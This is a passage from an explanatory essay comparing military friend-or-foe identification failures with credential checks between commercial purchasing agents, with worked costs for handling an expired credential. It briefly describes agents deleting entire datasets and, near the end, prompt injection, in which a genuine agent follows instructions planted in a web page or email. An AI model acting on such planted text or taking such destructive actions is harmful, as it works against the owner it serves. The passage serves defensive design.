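But the military cases show that appointing someone is not enough. An officer on the AWACS had the authority to stop the attack, and the captain of the *Gettysburg* was clearly responsible for his ship's missiles, but both lacked essential information. The safety lead in the experiment could run the complete program and see the results, which may be why the appointment helped. Military crews also faced rank, fatigue and fear, so similar behaviour in agents may have different causes. A coder that ignores a fault outside its own part, for example, may be following its instructions closely.

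None of the agents in the experiment pretended to be something else, so perfect credentials would not have closed the gap. A team needs someone to check the result as well as the identities of those who produced it.

### An expired credential

Suppose a company's purchasing agent is about to order £5,000 of paper and pay in advance. The supplier's agent presents a credential that expired the night before. The purchasing agent can refuse and order elsewhere, check with the supplier, or proceed.

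An expired credential is more informative than a missing IFF reply because it shows who issued it and when it stopped being valid. Most likely, somebody forgot to renew it. But a thief may have found an old credential, or the supplier may have let it lapse because it no longer uses the agent.

The following figures are invented. Buying elsewhere costs an extra £200, checking costs £5 in delay and is always accurate, and an impostor would keep the £5,000. The table shows the average cost of each choice for two mixes of honest agents and impostors, counting only agents with expired credentials.

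| Choice | 1 impostor per 100 honest agents | 10 impostors per 100 honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and buy elsewhere | £200 | £200 |
| Check, and buy elsewhere if it is an impostor | £7 | £23 |
| Proceed | £50 | £455 |

Checking is best in both columns. If the agent could not check, it should proceed in the first case and refuse in the second, even though the credential looks the same in both. In the first case, proceeding would be better than checking if the delay cost more than about £48, perhaps because a printing press was standing idle.

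The check has to use evidence from a source other than the agent being checked. An impostor would confirm its own authority, so the buyer's agent should contact the supplier at an address it already has on file, or ask whoever issued the credential. Meanwhile, it can do tasks that require no trust, such as comparing prices.

An A2A agent that needs a credential or a person's approval can pause its task by marking it "authorization required" and explaining why. According to Ghumare, whoever receives the request can answer, negotiate, refuse or pass it up to the person or agent they work for. Pausing does not grant permission, and a credential obtained during the pause does not automatically cover later messages. These rules avoid the ambiguity of the 2003 order to make the Patriot launchers ready.

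The agent should not send every expired credential to an employee. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them without thinking. Software could handle routine renewals, and employees could review large orders and cases where the supplier cannot be reached. If ten suppliers' credentials all seem to expire in the same minute, the agent should first check whether its own clock is wrong.

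### Where the comparison fails

Designers can require a software agent to have better evidence before it acts than commanders can require of a crew under missile attack. A Patriot crew may die if it waits, while a late paper order is usually just an inconvenience. Software can also ask again, hold a payment or cancel an order.

Some actions are hard to undo, though. An agent cannot recall confidential data after sending it, and NIST mentions agents that delete entire datasets. Even asking again needs care, because A2A allows the same notification to arrive more than once, and an agent that treats each copy as new might pay the same bill twice.

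The division into friends and foes also fits commerce poorly. A genuine supplier's agent may try to overcharge, and a stranger's agent may offer a fair deal. The important questions are usually whether the agent has permission for a particular transaction and who will pay if something goes wrong. Identity binding helps with the second, because a buyer who knows which company an agent represents can seek a refund, which isn't possible after a shootdown.

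A genuine agent can also start working against its owner without anyone stealing its key. In "prompt injection", an agent reads text, such as a web page or an email, and follows instructions contained in it. The agent's credential stays valid throughout. Booth and colleagues ask how to prevent this and how to limit the damage when prevention fails. The nearest military parallel is Belenko's defection in a Soviet fighter, but pilots very rarely defect, while misleading text takes little effort to produce.

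The largest difference is how many impostors one stolen code or key makes possible. An enemy who captures IFF codes can imitate many friendly aircraft, but needs a real aircraft for each one and has to fly it to the right place. Someone who steals the key that authenticates 5,000 software agents can copy it with almost no effort and use it everywhere at once. Every partner that trusts the key would accept the impostors, and checking with a second partner that relies on the same key would add no evidence.

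Giving each agent its own key limits the damage from a single theft, unless the thief gets the key used to issue all the others. Short-lived credentials also help, but they cause more false rejections. Suppose each of 5,000 agents renews its credential once a day, and one renewal in 1,000 fails. About five honest agents a day will then have expired credentials. With hourly renewal, a stolen credential works for at most an hour instead of a day, but about 120 renewals fail each day. If other agents refuse every agent whose renewal failed, the owners of the refused agents will be tempted to go back to long-lived keys.
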